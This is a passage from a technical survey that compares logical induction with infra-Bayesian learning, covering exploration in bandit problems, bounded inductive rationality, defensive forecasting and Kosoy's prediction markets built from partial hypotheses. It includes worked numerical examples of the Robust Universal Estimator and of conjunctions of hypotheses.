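In the two-arm example, suppose the market gives a 1/8 chance that B always pays 0.9 and a 7/8 chance that it always pays 0.1, for an estimate of 0.2. Pulling B once loses an expected 0.3 but reveals which is true. With probability 1/8, the agent then gains 0.4 on every later day, for an expected gain of 0.05 a day, so the pull is worthwhile if more than six days remain after it. This reasoning requires the agent to care about its total reward over time, but, as *Musings on Exploration* points out, the usual way of deciding with logical inductors scores each round separately.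 Separate scores also can't represent a trap, whose harm comes in later rounds.

However, if the market is certain that B pays 0.2, the experiment has no expected value and the agent never pulls B. AIXI already explores for the value of information, and a dogmatic prior still stops it. Demski had no theorem, and says that he hadn't worked out a detailed theory. He lists what he thinks one would need to assume:

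- There are no traps. In the weaker version, the environment has none and the market is nearly certain of this from the start. In the stronger version, one makes no assumption about initial beliefs and shows that believing in traps is the only thing that stops a patient agent from exploring enough.
- The agent gets enough feedback about how well it is doing, for example through regular rewards.
- There are no problems like Newcomb's, in which an action is evidence of something it doesn't cause.
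- Either the true environment is among the hypotheses, or some trader tracks it well enough. Demski suspects that the second condition could replace realizability but doesn't say how.

The assumption about Newcomb's problem belongs to a decision theory that Demski describes mainly to reject. In that theory, traders bet on what would have happened under each action, and the market never refunds their bets. Suppose the prizes in Newcomb's problem are $10 and $1, and an agent takes only the opaque box and gets $10. If most of the market's wealth belongs to traders betting that the choice can't affect the contents, the market's estimate of what both boxes would have paid is $11. A trader that correctly bet on $1 can't prove it was right and probably never gets its money back. Refunding bets protects such traders but leaves the estimate for arm B uncorrected. Demski prefers something like refunded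 bets, and expects that the agent would most likely still have to take any action it was certain it wouldn't take.

He also sketches how an agent might learn to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that predicts its decisions but not the output of a random number generator. The agent chooses from a finite list of mixtures, such as "rock or paper with equal probability". If a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, always playing rock scores 0 against this opponent, and mixing rock and paper equally averages 0.25. Mixing all three equally averages 0.5, the most the agent can guarantee. This would be an ordinary bandit problem if the opponent always made its best reply, but the opponent could instead let a worse mixture win for a while to mislead the agent.

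Demski considers a trader that predicts that no mixture will do better than the equal one in the long run. If the trader is wrong, some other mixture is earning more than 0.5, so the agent does well anyway. If the trader is right, the agent should converge to the equal mixture. This sketch deals with a deceptive opponent, but it assumes that the market learns the value of the equal mixture correctly, which requires the agent to have tried it often enough. If the market's estimate for the equal mixture were 0.1, the agent could keep mixing rock and paper and earning 0.25, and the trader's prediction would not raise the estimate.

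In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Kosoy argued that whether an environment has traps depends on how we divide up our uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to permanent success with probability 70% and permanent failure with probability 30%, while B gives each outcome a 50% chance. If we treat this as a single random environment, A is the best choice. But if we treat it as a mixture of environments in which each action's outcome is fixed, it is a trap, because no agent can do well in all of them. She concluded that we can't expect to build an agent that copes with every trap, but we can aim for one that does as well as possible given our beliefs. She also gave a computational reason to use cruder exploration methods. For small decision processes, a form of Thompson sampling runs in polynomial time, while she thought, without being certain, that computing the ideal trade-off takes longer.

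### Acting on optimistic models

Another remedy is to favour optimistic models that experience hasn't refuted, since an agent corrects overestimates by acting on them. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent that does this with a finite list of models, each of which maps a strategy to a reward. The agent keeps the models that correctly predict the reward from its own behaviour, selects the one with the highest achievable reward, and follows the best strategy in that model.

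In the two-arm example, an agent that has only pulled A keeps both a model in which B's reward is 0.2 and one in which it is 0.9, because both predict A's reward correctly. It acts on the more promising model and pulls B, so it never needs a separate exploration step. If B's reward had been only 0.2, the agent would have rejected that model and returned to A.

This stops working with infinitely many models. Suppose a button gives electric shocks forever, and for every n the agent has a model in which the shocks end after n presses and each later press gives a reward of 1. However many shocks the agent has had, some model still predicts that the next press will be rewarded, so the agent keeps pressing. The method also treats each choice separately. Its original paper claimed that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on a given list, but the improved write-up gives a counterexample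 and leaves a narrower version as a conjecture.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues make testing part of the definition of rationality. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates its reward as a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis likewise consists of a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

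First, it must not overestimate on average. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is its reward, then in the limit

(1/T) × Σ (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ 0.

Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over these tests, and it must tend to minus infinity in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

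The hypothesis that recommends arm B promises a reward of 0.9. B always gives that reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is at least 0.9. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, its average reward must also approach at least 0.9, and only B gives that much. A hypothesis that values B at 0.2 can't prevent this, because the agent has to test only hypotheses that promise more than it expects. Both conditions are necessary. Without the ban on overestimation, an agent could always estimate 1 and never have to test anything.

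The general theorem is that if an efficient hypothesis can in each round identify an option guaranteed to pay at least Lₜ when chosen, then in the limit the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. No hypothesis has to describe the whole environment. The guarantee also doesn't involve what untaken options would have paid, which may not be well defined when the environment depends on the agent's choice.

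The agent chooses by auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round. Its allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can always eventually afford another test, but the average total paid out per round tends to zero. Running the auction takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses. It must take longer because otherwise a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice in time, always promise 1 for a different option, and never be tested.

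The choice of allowance greatly affects how long learning takes. One of the paper's examples gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the correct hypothesis about B is tenth on the list and the best rival bids 0.5 for A. The hypothesis about B must accumulate 0.5 to win its first auction, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which also meets the requirements, reduces this to about 660 rounds but weakens the bound on overestimation. After 660 rounds, that bound is about 0.12 per round instead of 0.02.

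The criterion counts only the reward in the current round, so it does not protect against permanent mistakes. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a reward of 1 for a dangerous action, the agent has to keep testing it, because each test lowers the hypothesis's record by at most 1. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a different auction format could optimize across several decisions, but they don't develop this. They also leave open whether a stronger version of the criterion could imply the coherence properties of logical inductors.

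Randomizing would be another way to fix decisions based on logical inductors, and Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that inductors with pseudorandom actions could be used to build agents that meet their criterion. They object to making randomization a requirement of rationality, partly because the usual standard of low regret can then favor an agent that earns less. Let p be the probability that an agent chooses option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more than that. Always choosing option 1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because option 2 would have given 1. Always choosing option 2 has no regret but earns only 1/4. This objection concerns regret measured against the option not taken, so it doesn't directly apply to Appel and Kosoy's benchmark, which is the worst-case value of a true model.

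### Whether exploitability is the right standard

Kosoy has claimed in an online discussion that logical induction has no interesting guarantees in reinforcement learning and doesn't solve the problems infra-Bayesianism was designed for. In the discussion of Demski's 2021 post, she asked why it should matter whether traders can exploit an agent's beliefs if the environment doesn't allow the trades. In her view, standards for beliefs should come from what helps an agent achieve its goals.

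The two-arm example supports her claim. An agent can lose 0.4 a day without being exploitable, because nobody can collect on a bet about B. An agent can also be exploitable and lose nothing. If the market's estimate for B were 0.7, a trader could gain 0.2 a day indefinitely, but the agent would still pull B every day.

Demski accepted the point as a weakness. He argued in defence that arguments from exploitability imply many properties that seem desirable for other reasons, and added that a formal connection to more practical standards "would be great". The theorems on calibration and on patterns among unproved sentences are good evidence for his defence. They show that the criterion is a useful standard for beliefs, but they don't answer Kosoy's question about actions.

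Demski also described a case where logical induction might help an agent choose. In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants only that someone presses a button eventually, and can always put this off until tomorrow. Demski argued that the estimate for pressing today should approach 1. If the agent never pressed, the estimate for waiting should stay below 1, because the market would still assign some probability to the button never being pressed. The agent should therefore press it at some point. Kosoy said she would like to see a rigorous theorem, and Demski didn't give one.

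Demski wrote in 2021 that the conditions under which infra-Bayesian agents can learn were still largely open. Kosoy replied that an absence of traps is enough for learning, and gave the example of a finite set of hypotheses about separate episodes. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds have since made these conditions much more precise for repeated decisions.

Partly inspired by logical induction, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an auction among limited hypotheses can guarantee reward without realizability. This is evidence that market-like methods are useful for more than forecasting. But the guarantee comes from a new criterion that scores hypotheses by the rewards they deliver, and the link back to logical inductors is still a conjecture. Kosoy's claim about logical induction itself therefore seems right, especially for reinforcement learning problems in which an action affects what rewards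 the agent can get later.

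## Prediction markets whose traders are partial hypotheses

The estimator in Appel and Kosoy's decision algorithm is a prediction market. Like a logical inductor, it sets odds at which its traders can't gain as a group. If a trader could keep profiting from an error, the market has to correct it. But most of the traders in this market represent partial hypotheses. Kosoy first developed this idea in 2017 for forecasting alone, and the underlying mechanism is more than a decade older.

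### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, treat forecasting as a game against a single trader. In each round, the trader announces how many shares S(p) it will buy at each possible price p, with negative numbers for sales. The forecaster then announces a price, and a bit y arrives that is either 0 or 1. The trader's wealth changes by

S(p) × (y − p).

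If S is continuous, the forecaster can always find a price at which the trader can't gain. If S(p) is zero at some price, the forecaster chooses that price and the trader makes no bet. Otherwise S is positive everywhere or negative everywhere. The forecaster announces 1 if S is positive, so that the trader buys at the highest price, or 0 if S is negative, so that it sells at the lowest. The forecaster can find a suitable price by repeatedly halving the range of prices, and ten halvings narrow the range to a width of about a thousandth.

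*Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Levin with an earlier version of this result, about tests of randomness, and Takemura with extending it in 2004 from bits to any compact space of outcomes. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) applies the method to forecasters who can learn from a group of experts.

The quality of the forecasts depends on which trader the forecaster defends against. Suppose the trader bets that past errors will continue, buying if the bits so far add up to more than the forecasts and selling if they add up to less. The number of shares it trades doesn't depend on today's price, so the forecaster always announces 0 or 1. Vovk and colleagues show that the total error then never exceeds 1. For a fair coin, the forecasts are right on average, even though each one is 0 or 1, which means complete certainty.

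A more useful trader concentrates on errors made at similar prices:

S(p) = Σ exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/(4σ²)) × (yᵢ − pᵢ),

summed over all past rounds i. If forecasts near 0.6 have been too low, S is positive near 0.6, and the forecaster has to look elsewhere for a price. Vovk and colleagues tested this rule with σ = 0.01 on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, and its forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule of succession. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and rose after the second, with a pause near 0.5. Laplace's rule reacts much more slowly, and would give about 0.25 at the end of the zeros and 0.5 at the end of the ones.

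*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a tutorial on these methods, describes them as making predictions "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes".

### Traders built from partial hypotheses

Kosoy replaces the single price with a forecast of the entire future, meaning a probability distribution over all infinite sequences that begin with the observations so far. A trader bets by choosing a function f that assigns a payment to every sequence. It pays the expected value of f under the forecast F, so its gain is

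f(actual sequence) − E_F(f).

For example, let f equal 1 if the next two bits match and 0 otherwise. If the forecast probability of a match is 0.6, the trader gains 0.4 when the bits match and loses 0.6 when they don't.

The function f can depend on the forecast, as long as it does so continuously. Kosoy proves that there is always a forecast that puts all its probability on the sequences where f pays the most. The expected payment under that forecast is the highest possible payment, so the trader can't gain from any outcome. For a single bit, this reduces to the three cases of defensive forecasting. The general proof uses the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces.

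As in the logical induction algorithm, budgets and weights combine a countable list of traders into one. The weights can fall much more slowly than 2^−k. Kosoy gives the kth trader a weight of 1/k², so the thousandth trader has a weight of one millionth.

The partial hypotheses determine which traders are on the list. Suppose the forecast lies outside the set of distributions that a hypothesis allows. Because the set is convex, the Hahn–Banach theorem implies that some function f has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set than under the forecast. In two dimensions, this means that one can draw a straight line between a convex shape and a point outside it. If the hypothesis is true, a trader that bets on f expects to gain whichever distribution in the set is correct. For the copied bits, f can be the bet that the next pair will match, because every distribution in the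 set makes a match certain.

Kosoy gives each hypothesis a series of traders with different tolerances. Let r be the distance from the forecast to the hypothesis's set. A trader with tolerance e makes no bet while r is at most e. When r is larger, it bets at most r − e, and its expected gain is at least r × (r − e)/2 if the hypothesis is true. The expected gain is therefore at least e/2 times the size of the bet. Some bets stay open for a long time because they depend on observations far in the future, so the trader places a new bet only when the best and worst possible totals from its earlier bets differ by at most 1.

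Even if the hypothesis is true, the trader can lose individual bets, because the observations may be random. But its expected gains grow in proportion to the total size of its bets, and its luck tends to average out. With probability one, its losses stay bounded, and if the total size of its bets is infinite, so are its gains. The forecaster doesn't allow infinite gains, so the total must be finite and the bets must shrink towards zero. This means that in the limit r is at most e. Using traders with tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on gives Kosoy's theorem:

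For any countable list of partial hypotheses, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every true hypothesis on the list.

Convergence here means that the distance from the forecast to the set of distributions the hypothesis allows, given the observations so far, goes to zero. Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the original set gives this set. Updating this way made an agent abandon its best plan in the urn example, but it does no harm here because the forecaster has no plan.

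### What the theorem implies for the copied bits

The theorem measures distance with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also known as the earth mover's distance. For two distributions P and Q,

d(P, Q) = max over f of (E_P(f) − E_Q(f)),

where f ranges over functions whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. The slope depends on how far apart two sequences are. For the copied bits, Kosoy sets the distance between two possible futures at 1 if they differ in the next bit, 1/2 if they first differ one bit later, 1/4 if they first differ two bits later, and so on.

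This scale moves forward with each observation. On a fixed scale, any two futures would become very close after enough observations, because they share a long past. All forecasts would then converge to one another, and the theorem would be trivially true.

Suppose the copying rule is true and on the list, and a new pair is about to begin. If the forecast is at distance d from the rule, the probability it gives to a mismatch k pairs after the next one is at most

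(1 + 2^(2k+1)) × d.

When d is 0.001, the chance of a mismatch in the next pair is at most 0.3%. The bound rises to 51% for the pair four places after that, and for the fifth it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. As d goes to zero, the forecast probability that any particular future pair will match approaches 1, but more slowly for distant pairs. Scales that shrink more slowly keep the forecasts reliable for longer, but each choice of scale gives a different forecaster.

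This is weaker than the convergence in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem for Bayesian learners. For example, a forecaster might predict, after n pairs, that the next n pairs will match and that all later bits will be fair coin flips. Its forecasts converge to the copying rule in Kosoy's sense, yet it always gives zero probability to the claim that every future pair will match. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which uses total variation distance, rules this out when the true distribution is in the learner's class.

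Older methods can handle the copied bits if the task is only to predict the next bit. Kosoy notes that this task is a case of the "sleeping experts" problem in online learning, where some forecasters predict only at certain times. Partial hypotheses are more general because they can also constrain part of an observation or just limit its probability to a range.

MIRI's *New paper*, a short announcement of the result, presents it as a way for an agent to predict environments at least as complex as itself. The theorem covers such environments but proves only that a suitable forecaster exists. Kosoy sets computational complexity aside, and the proof gives no procedure for calculating the forecasts.

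### The Robust Universal Estimator

The 2017 theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Appel and Kosoy's Robust Universal Estimator provides a rate for a finite list of N hypotheses, and it makes forecasts for an agent that chooses actions. Before each round, the market sets odds on the next observation for every available action. After the agent acts, only the bets for the chosen action settle.

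Each hypothesis M has its own trader, which starts with 1/(2N) of the total wealth. Nearly all the rest belongs to a pessimistic trader, which bets that the reward will be lower than the market's estimate. A tiny share goes to a trader whose hypothesis is that all observations are equally likely. This trader keeps every market probability above zero so that the wealth update never divides by zero.

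For each action a, the market's odds are the distribution q that minimizes

Σ 2 × w_M × D²(q, M(a)) + w_P × c × E_q(reward).

The sum covers all traders except the pessimistic one. w_M is the wealth of the trader for M, w_P is the pessimistic trader's wealth, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance from q to the nearest distribution in M(a). The constant c is the smaller of √(ln 2/T) and 1/2, where T is the number of rounds. The odds are therefore a compromise among the hypotheses, with more weight on richer traders and a slight bias towards low rewards.

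Suppose the agent then takes action a and sees observation o. Let m be the market's odds and let q_M be the distribution in M(a) nearest to them. The market multiplies the wealth of the trader for M by

√(q_M(o)/m(o)) + D²(m, M(a)),

and the pessimistic trader's wealth by

1 + c × (reward expected under m − reward received).

### One update

Suppose an arm either pays or doesn't, the market gives a payout a probability of 0.5, and one trader's hypothesis is that the probability is at least 0.9. The nearest distribution in its set is 0.9, and the squared distance is

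1 − √(0.5 × 0.9) − √(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.106.

If the arm pays, the market multiplies the trader's wealth by √(0.9/0.5) + 0.106, which is 1.447. If it doesn't pay, the factor is √(0.1/0.5) + 0.106, or 0.553. At the market's odds, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. If the true probability is 0.9, the average is 0.9 × 1.447 + 0.1 × 0.553 = 1.358, and higher if the true probability is above 0.9.

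Now suppose the only other trader has the opposite hypothesis, that the arm pays with probability at most 0.1. If the two are equally rich, the pricing rule gives a payout a probability of 0.5. When the arm pays, their total wealth stays the same, but the first trader's share rises from 50% to 72%. In the next round, the pricing rule raises the probability to 0.71. A Bayesian that started with equal weights on exact probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would move further, from 0.5 to 0.82.

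Total wealth stays constant because the market chooses the odds that minimize the sum of the traders' terms in the pricing rule. If the odds shift slightly towards some outcome, each trader's term changes at a rate equal to the trader's wealth times one minus the trader's factor for that outcome. At the minimum these changes sum to zero, so the wealth-weighted average factor is 1 for every outcome.

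If the market's odds are already inside a hypothesis's set, the nearest distribution is the market's own, so the factor is 1 and the trader neither gains nor loses. This is why the market needs the pessimistic trader. In the earlier example, where an estimator keeps predicting 0.9 for an arm whose average reward is 0.8, the trader for the true hypothesis, "at least 0.7", doesn't bet against the prediction. The pessimistic trader does, and gains 0.1 × c of its wealth per round on average. With 10,000 rounds, c is 0.0083, so it would double its wealth in about 830 rounds. It starts with almost half of the total wealth, so the market can't keep making this error for much longer than that.

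### Bounds on error and optimism

Because total wealth is constant, no trader can end up with more than all of it. The trader for a hypothesis starts with 1/(2N), so its wealth can grow at most by a factor of 2N. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of one divided by the trader's factor is at most 1 − D². In the example above, with a true probability of 0.9, this expected value is 0.80 and the limit is 0.89. Multiplying over all rounds and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the trader's wealth grows by at least the sum of the squared distances minus ln(1/δ). This growth can't exceed ln(2N), so

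sum of squared distances ≤ ln(2N/δ).

This is the inaccuracy bound, which Appel and Kosoy note is close to the one for Bayesian updating with ordinary hypotheses. The bound is 12.2 with 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01. If the hypothesis that an arm pays with probability at least 0.9 is true and the agent always pulls that arm, then with probability 0.99 the market can stay at 0.5 for at most 115 rounds and at 0.8 for at most about 1,200.

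The optimism bound comes from the pessimistic trader in a similar way. Its wealth can at most double, which limits the total overestimate of the rewards received to 2 × √(T × ln 2). Allowing for luck in the agent's actions and the rewards adds a second term, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

total overestimate of expected reward ≤ √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the first term is 167 and the second is 303.

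An infinite class needs an extra step. Appel and Kosoy choose K hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within Hellinger distance η of at least one of them. They enlarge each of the K sets by η and run the market on the enlarged sets. If any hypothesis in the class is true, so is at least one enlarged set. The inaccuracy bound becomes

2 × ln(2K/δ) + 8Tη²,

and one can choose η to make it as small as possible. For example, suppose the class contains "this arm pays with probability at least q" for every q from 0 to 1. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, 158 enlarged sets are enough, and the bound is about 22.

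In the regret bound for Estimations to Decisions, the inaccuracy bound sets ε and the optimism bound is added directly. If the decision-estimation coefficient equals ε, increasing the number of hypotheses from 1,000 to a million raises the regret bound's first term from about 700 to about 870 over 10,000 rounds.

Both bounds average over the actions that the agent is likely to take, so they don't prevent errors about actions it avoids. If the agent never pulls arm B, the market can keep a false estimate of B's reward, just as a logical inductor can. The decision algorithm deals with this through the coefficient, which gives B some chance of being chosen as long as a hypothesis under which B's reward is 0.9 stays on the list. The market's estimate for B doesn't count against that hypothesis while the agent avoids B.

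### How these markets differ from a logical inductor

| | Logical inductor | Forecaster from 2017 | Robust Universal Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the bets | Logical sentences | The whole sequence of observations | The next observation, given an action |
| Traders | Every polynomial-time trader | Traders for a countable list of partial hypotheses | One for each of N partial hypotheses, plus two others |
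| Method of finding prices | Search for an approximate fixed point | Fixed point, with no procedure for finding it | Minimization of a convex function |
| Guarantee | No efficient trader exploits the prices | Forecasts converge to every true hypothesis | Limits on inaccuracy and optimism if a hypothesis is true |
| Rate of learning | No computable rate in general | No rate given | Total squared distance of at most ln(2N/δ) |

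Replacing sentences with observations makes the market's task easier in two ways. Forecasts in Kosoy's market and in the Robust Universal Estimator are always probability distributions, so they obey the laws of probability from the start, whereas a logical inductor has to learn those laws from its traders. Bets in the estimator also settle at the end of each round, which avoids the long delays that can slow a logical inductor's learning. But neither of the newer markets represents uncertainty about what follows from a set of axioms.

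The choice of traders affects what the market can learn. Suppose the estimator's only hypothesis is that an arm pays with probability at least 0.7, and the arm pays with probability 0.8. The pessimistic trader pulls the price down to about 0.7, the edge of the hypothesis's set. With 10,000 rounds and equal wealth, the price starts at about 0.697 and stays just below 0.7, because no trader in the market gains by pushing it higher. A logical inductor that received the payouts as data would include traders that buy at 0.7, so its price should rise to 0.8. The estimator's lower price is a poor forecast of how often the arm pays, but it is enough for a regret guarantee of 0.7 per round.

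Kosoy's theorem allows much longer lists. There are only countably many computer programs, so the list could include every partial hypothesis that a program can describe. The forecasts would then converge to every such hypothesis that is true. As with Solomonoff induction, these forecasts may be impossible to compute.

The guarantees of both newer markets require a true hypothesis on their lists, though it can be partial. Without one, there may be no trader that profits when the forecasts are wrong. A logical inductor's list already contains every efficient trader, but in the newer markets someone has to add a true hypothesis.

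The Robust Universal Estimator retains some protection even if every hypothesis is false. Let q_M be the forecast nearest to the market's forecast m that a given hypothesis allows. Each outcome o multiplies the trader's wealth by at least √(q_M(o)/m(o)), and the trader's wealth can grow by a factor of at most 2N in total. Taking logarithms shows that, on any data, the market's total log loss exceeds that of the forecasts q_M by at most 2 × ln(2N), which is 15.2 for 1,000 hypotheses. This bound resembles the Bayesian guarantee against false hypotheses and has the same weakness. It also doesn't guarantee any reward, since the environment can yield less than a false hypothesis's worst-case value.

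### Computing the odds

The Robust Universal Estimator's main practical advantage over a logical inductor is that it doesn't have to search for a fixed point. Nobody knows an efficient way to find fixed points of continuous functions in general, and the problem can be hard even with a modest number of traders. The estimator avoids this search because each trader's bets come from the slope of a convex function. A weighted sum of convex functions is also convex, so a standard optimization method can reach its minimum without getting stuck elsewhere. A similar approach would probably work for the traders in Kosoy's earlier market, with a smoothed version of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance.

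The estimator is feasible for short lists of hypotheses and small sets of observations. For each action, the market must find the nearest distribution in every hypothesis's set, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

Problems with many steps are much harder. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10^70 deterministic policies and 10^17 possible sequences of states and actions. For robust decision processes, Appel and Kosoy therefore design a special estimator that runs the same kind of market on the less detailed hypotheses described earlier. Its inaccuracy bound grows with the number of steps, the square of the number of states and the logarithm of the number of episodes. This keeps the amount of data manageable, but the computation may still be unmanageable.

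## What still separates the two theories

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes infra-Bayesian learning as a "one-winner type system" because the agent comes to fully believe only the most useful of the partial hypotheses that apply. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns all of them, in the sense that its prices violate each one only finitely often. He leaves open how much of this advantage carries over from forecasts to decisions.

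### One useful hypothesis or every true one

Suppose that two bits, x and y, arrive each day after the agent has acted. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.4. A risky action gives 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Hypothesis A is that x is always 1, with no constraint on y, and hypothesis B is that y is always 1, with no constraint on x. Both are true, so the risky action would give 1 every day. But under either hypothesis alone, the other bit could be 0, so the risky action could give 0. The highest reward the agent can guarantee is therefore 0.4 under each hypothesis, but 1 under their conjunction.

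If the agent's list contains only A and B, Appel and Kosoy's regret bound guarantees an average reward of only about 0.4. An agent that always plays safe has no regret against either hypothesis, but earns 0.6 a day less than it could.

An infra-Bayesian agent that gives A and B a prior weight of one half each does this. A still allows y to be 0 tomorrow, and B still allows x to be 0, however many pairs of 1s the agent sees. But the agent never fully believes either hypothesis, because A and B are symmetric and the update rule multiplies their weights by the same factor. Each weight stays at one half, so Demski's description fits the guarantee better than it fits the weights.

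The market that supplies forecasts to Appel and Kosoy's decision algorithm does combine the two rules. One trader raises the probability that x is 1, and another does the same for y. When there are 10,000 rounds and no rival hypotheses, the pricing rule puts almost all the probability on x and y both being 1 from the first round, so the market's estimate of the risky action's reward is about 1.

The decision algorithm doesn't have to act on this estimate. It minimizes the largest shortfall from the models' worst-case values and gives no credit for exceeding them. Both worst-case values are 0.4 here, so the safe and risky actions are tied at a shortfall of zero. Breaking ties in favour of the highest estimate would keep the regret bound and earn 1 a day in this example.

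Breaking ties isn't enough in general. Suppose the list also contains three false hypotheses, all of which predict that both bits will be 1 if the agent plays safe and 0 if it takes the risk. They differ only about a third action that never yields a reward. The market's combined estimate of the risky action's reward is about 0.3, so the agent plays safe. All five hypotheses then predict what it sees, so no trader gains or loses money and the estimate never changes.

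If the list contains the conjunction of A and B, the algorithm has to give the risky action some probability. The conjunction has a worst-case value of 1, and the agent's observations while playing safe don't count against it, so always playing safe would leave a possible shortfall of 0.6.

An agent that acts on a logical inductor's prices faces a similar problem. Suppose the market gives a 1% chance that at least one bit will be 0. If it gives a 10% chance that the agent will take the risk, its estimate for the risky action is at least 1 − 0.01/0.1, or 0.9. If it gives that choice only a 1% chance, the estimate can be as low as 0. Demski's claim therefore holds for forecasts, but neither theory guarantees the extra 0.6 a day.

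### The price of adding conjunctions

One repair is to add the conjunctions to the list. The table shows the effect for 20 hypotheses with a failure probability of 0.01. Its last column gives the first term of the regret bound over 10,000 rounds, assuming the decision-estimation coefficient equals ε throughout. This assumption favors the repair, because a larger class can have a larger coefficient.

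| Hypotheses on the list | Number | Inaccuracy bound, ln(2N/δ) | First term of regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 20 | 20 | 8.3 | 576 |
| With conjunctions of two | 210 | 10.6 | 653 |
| With conjunctions of up to three | 1,350 | 12.5 | 707 |
| With all conjunctions | 1,048,575 | 19.2 | 875 |

Adding every conjunction raises the regret term by about half, but the market must process about 52,000 times as many hypotheses each round. With 40 original hypotheses, there are about a trillion conjunctions, though the inaccuracy bound is still only 33. If useful plans rarely need more than three rules at once, the third row is a reasonable compromise.

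Outside repeated decisions, adding conjunctions can also make a learnable class unlearnable. Suppose an agent must press button 0 or button 1, and one of them ends all rewards. The environment reveals a bit the next day. The agent has three hypotheses: "the bit will be 0", "the bit will be 1", and "the button that matches the bit is safe". Under each hypothesis, every deterministic policy has a worst-case reward of 0, so no choice is worse than another and the class is trivially learnable. Conjoining the third hypothesis with each of the first two gives "button 0 is safe" and "button 1 is safe", the unlearnable pair described earlier.

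When the rules are about certainties and each round starts afresh, the agent can do without a list of conjunctions by assuming that every rule it hasn't seen broken is true and taking the action with the best worst case under all of them together. If the rules contradict each other about some action, it tries that action. Whenever the observation satisfies all the remaining rules, the reward is at least the worst-case value of the conjunction of the true rules, because extra rules can only raise that value. Otherwise, the agent discards at least one false rule. With 20 rules and rewards between 0 and 1, its total regret against the conjunction of the true rules is therefore at most 20.

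In the example with three false hypotheses, this agent would take the risk on the first day, see two 1s, and discard all three. As it stands, the method doesn't work for rules about probabilities, because a single observation rarely refutes them. Finding the best action can also be hard. If each observation has many bits and each rule concerns a few of them, checking whether the rules together allow a bad outcome can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

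Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) solves both problems for one class of hypotheses. The arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a fixed number of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. The paper's learner runs in polynomial time if the equations meet conditions on consistency and on the angle at which their solutions cross the edge of the ball. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

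The class includes conjunctions automatically, because combining two hypotheses only means listing both sets of equations. For example, suppose an arm is a number x between −1 and 1, an outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is the sum of the point's two coordinates. One rule is that the first coordinate averages x/2, and another is that the second does. The best expected reward that either rule alone guarantees is −0.37, while both together guarantee 1. If the class allows two equations and both rules are true, the learner's regret is measured against 1.

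The learner keeps a single ellipsoid representing the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found to be possible. It chooses an arm by assuming the worst about the outcome, with a penalty for outcomes far from the ellipsoid, and plays that arm until the average outcome is clearly incompatible with the ellipsoid. It then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically in T. In effect, the learner starts by assuming more equations than can be true and drops them when the data contradict them. Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with improving their regret bound from T^(2/3) to √T.

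They also show that this efficiency is easily lost. Learning becomes NP-hard (at least as hard as satisfiability) if the outcomes form a simplex, which is a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, instead of a ball. Requiring a ball is a serious restriction because distributions over finitely many observations form a simplex. Learning is also NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters. In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. In a further example, finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

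### Markets that quote two prices

In the discussion of his 2021 post, Demski suggested that a joint theory might be a market with a gap between its buying and selling prices. A credal set already defines such a gap. If its probabilities for rain range from 0.3 to 0.45, an agent following the worst-case rule will buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for less than 30 cents, sell one for more than 45 cents, and do neither at prices in between. A market with two prices could therefore avoid committing to a single probability, whereas a logical inductor has to give a single price even for a bit that follows no pattern.

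Two prices would also work for the conjunction example. If the market's buying prices for "x is 1" and "y is 1" are both 90 cents and come from one credal set, its buying price for "both are 1" is at least 80 cents. An agent that treated buying prices as guaranteed rewards would prefer the risky action to a sure 0.4.

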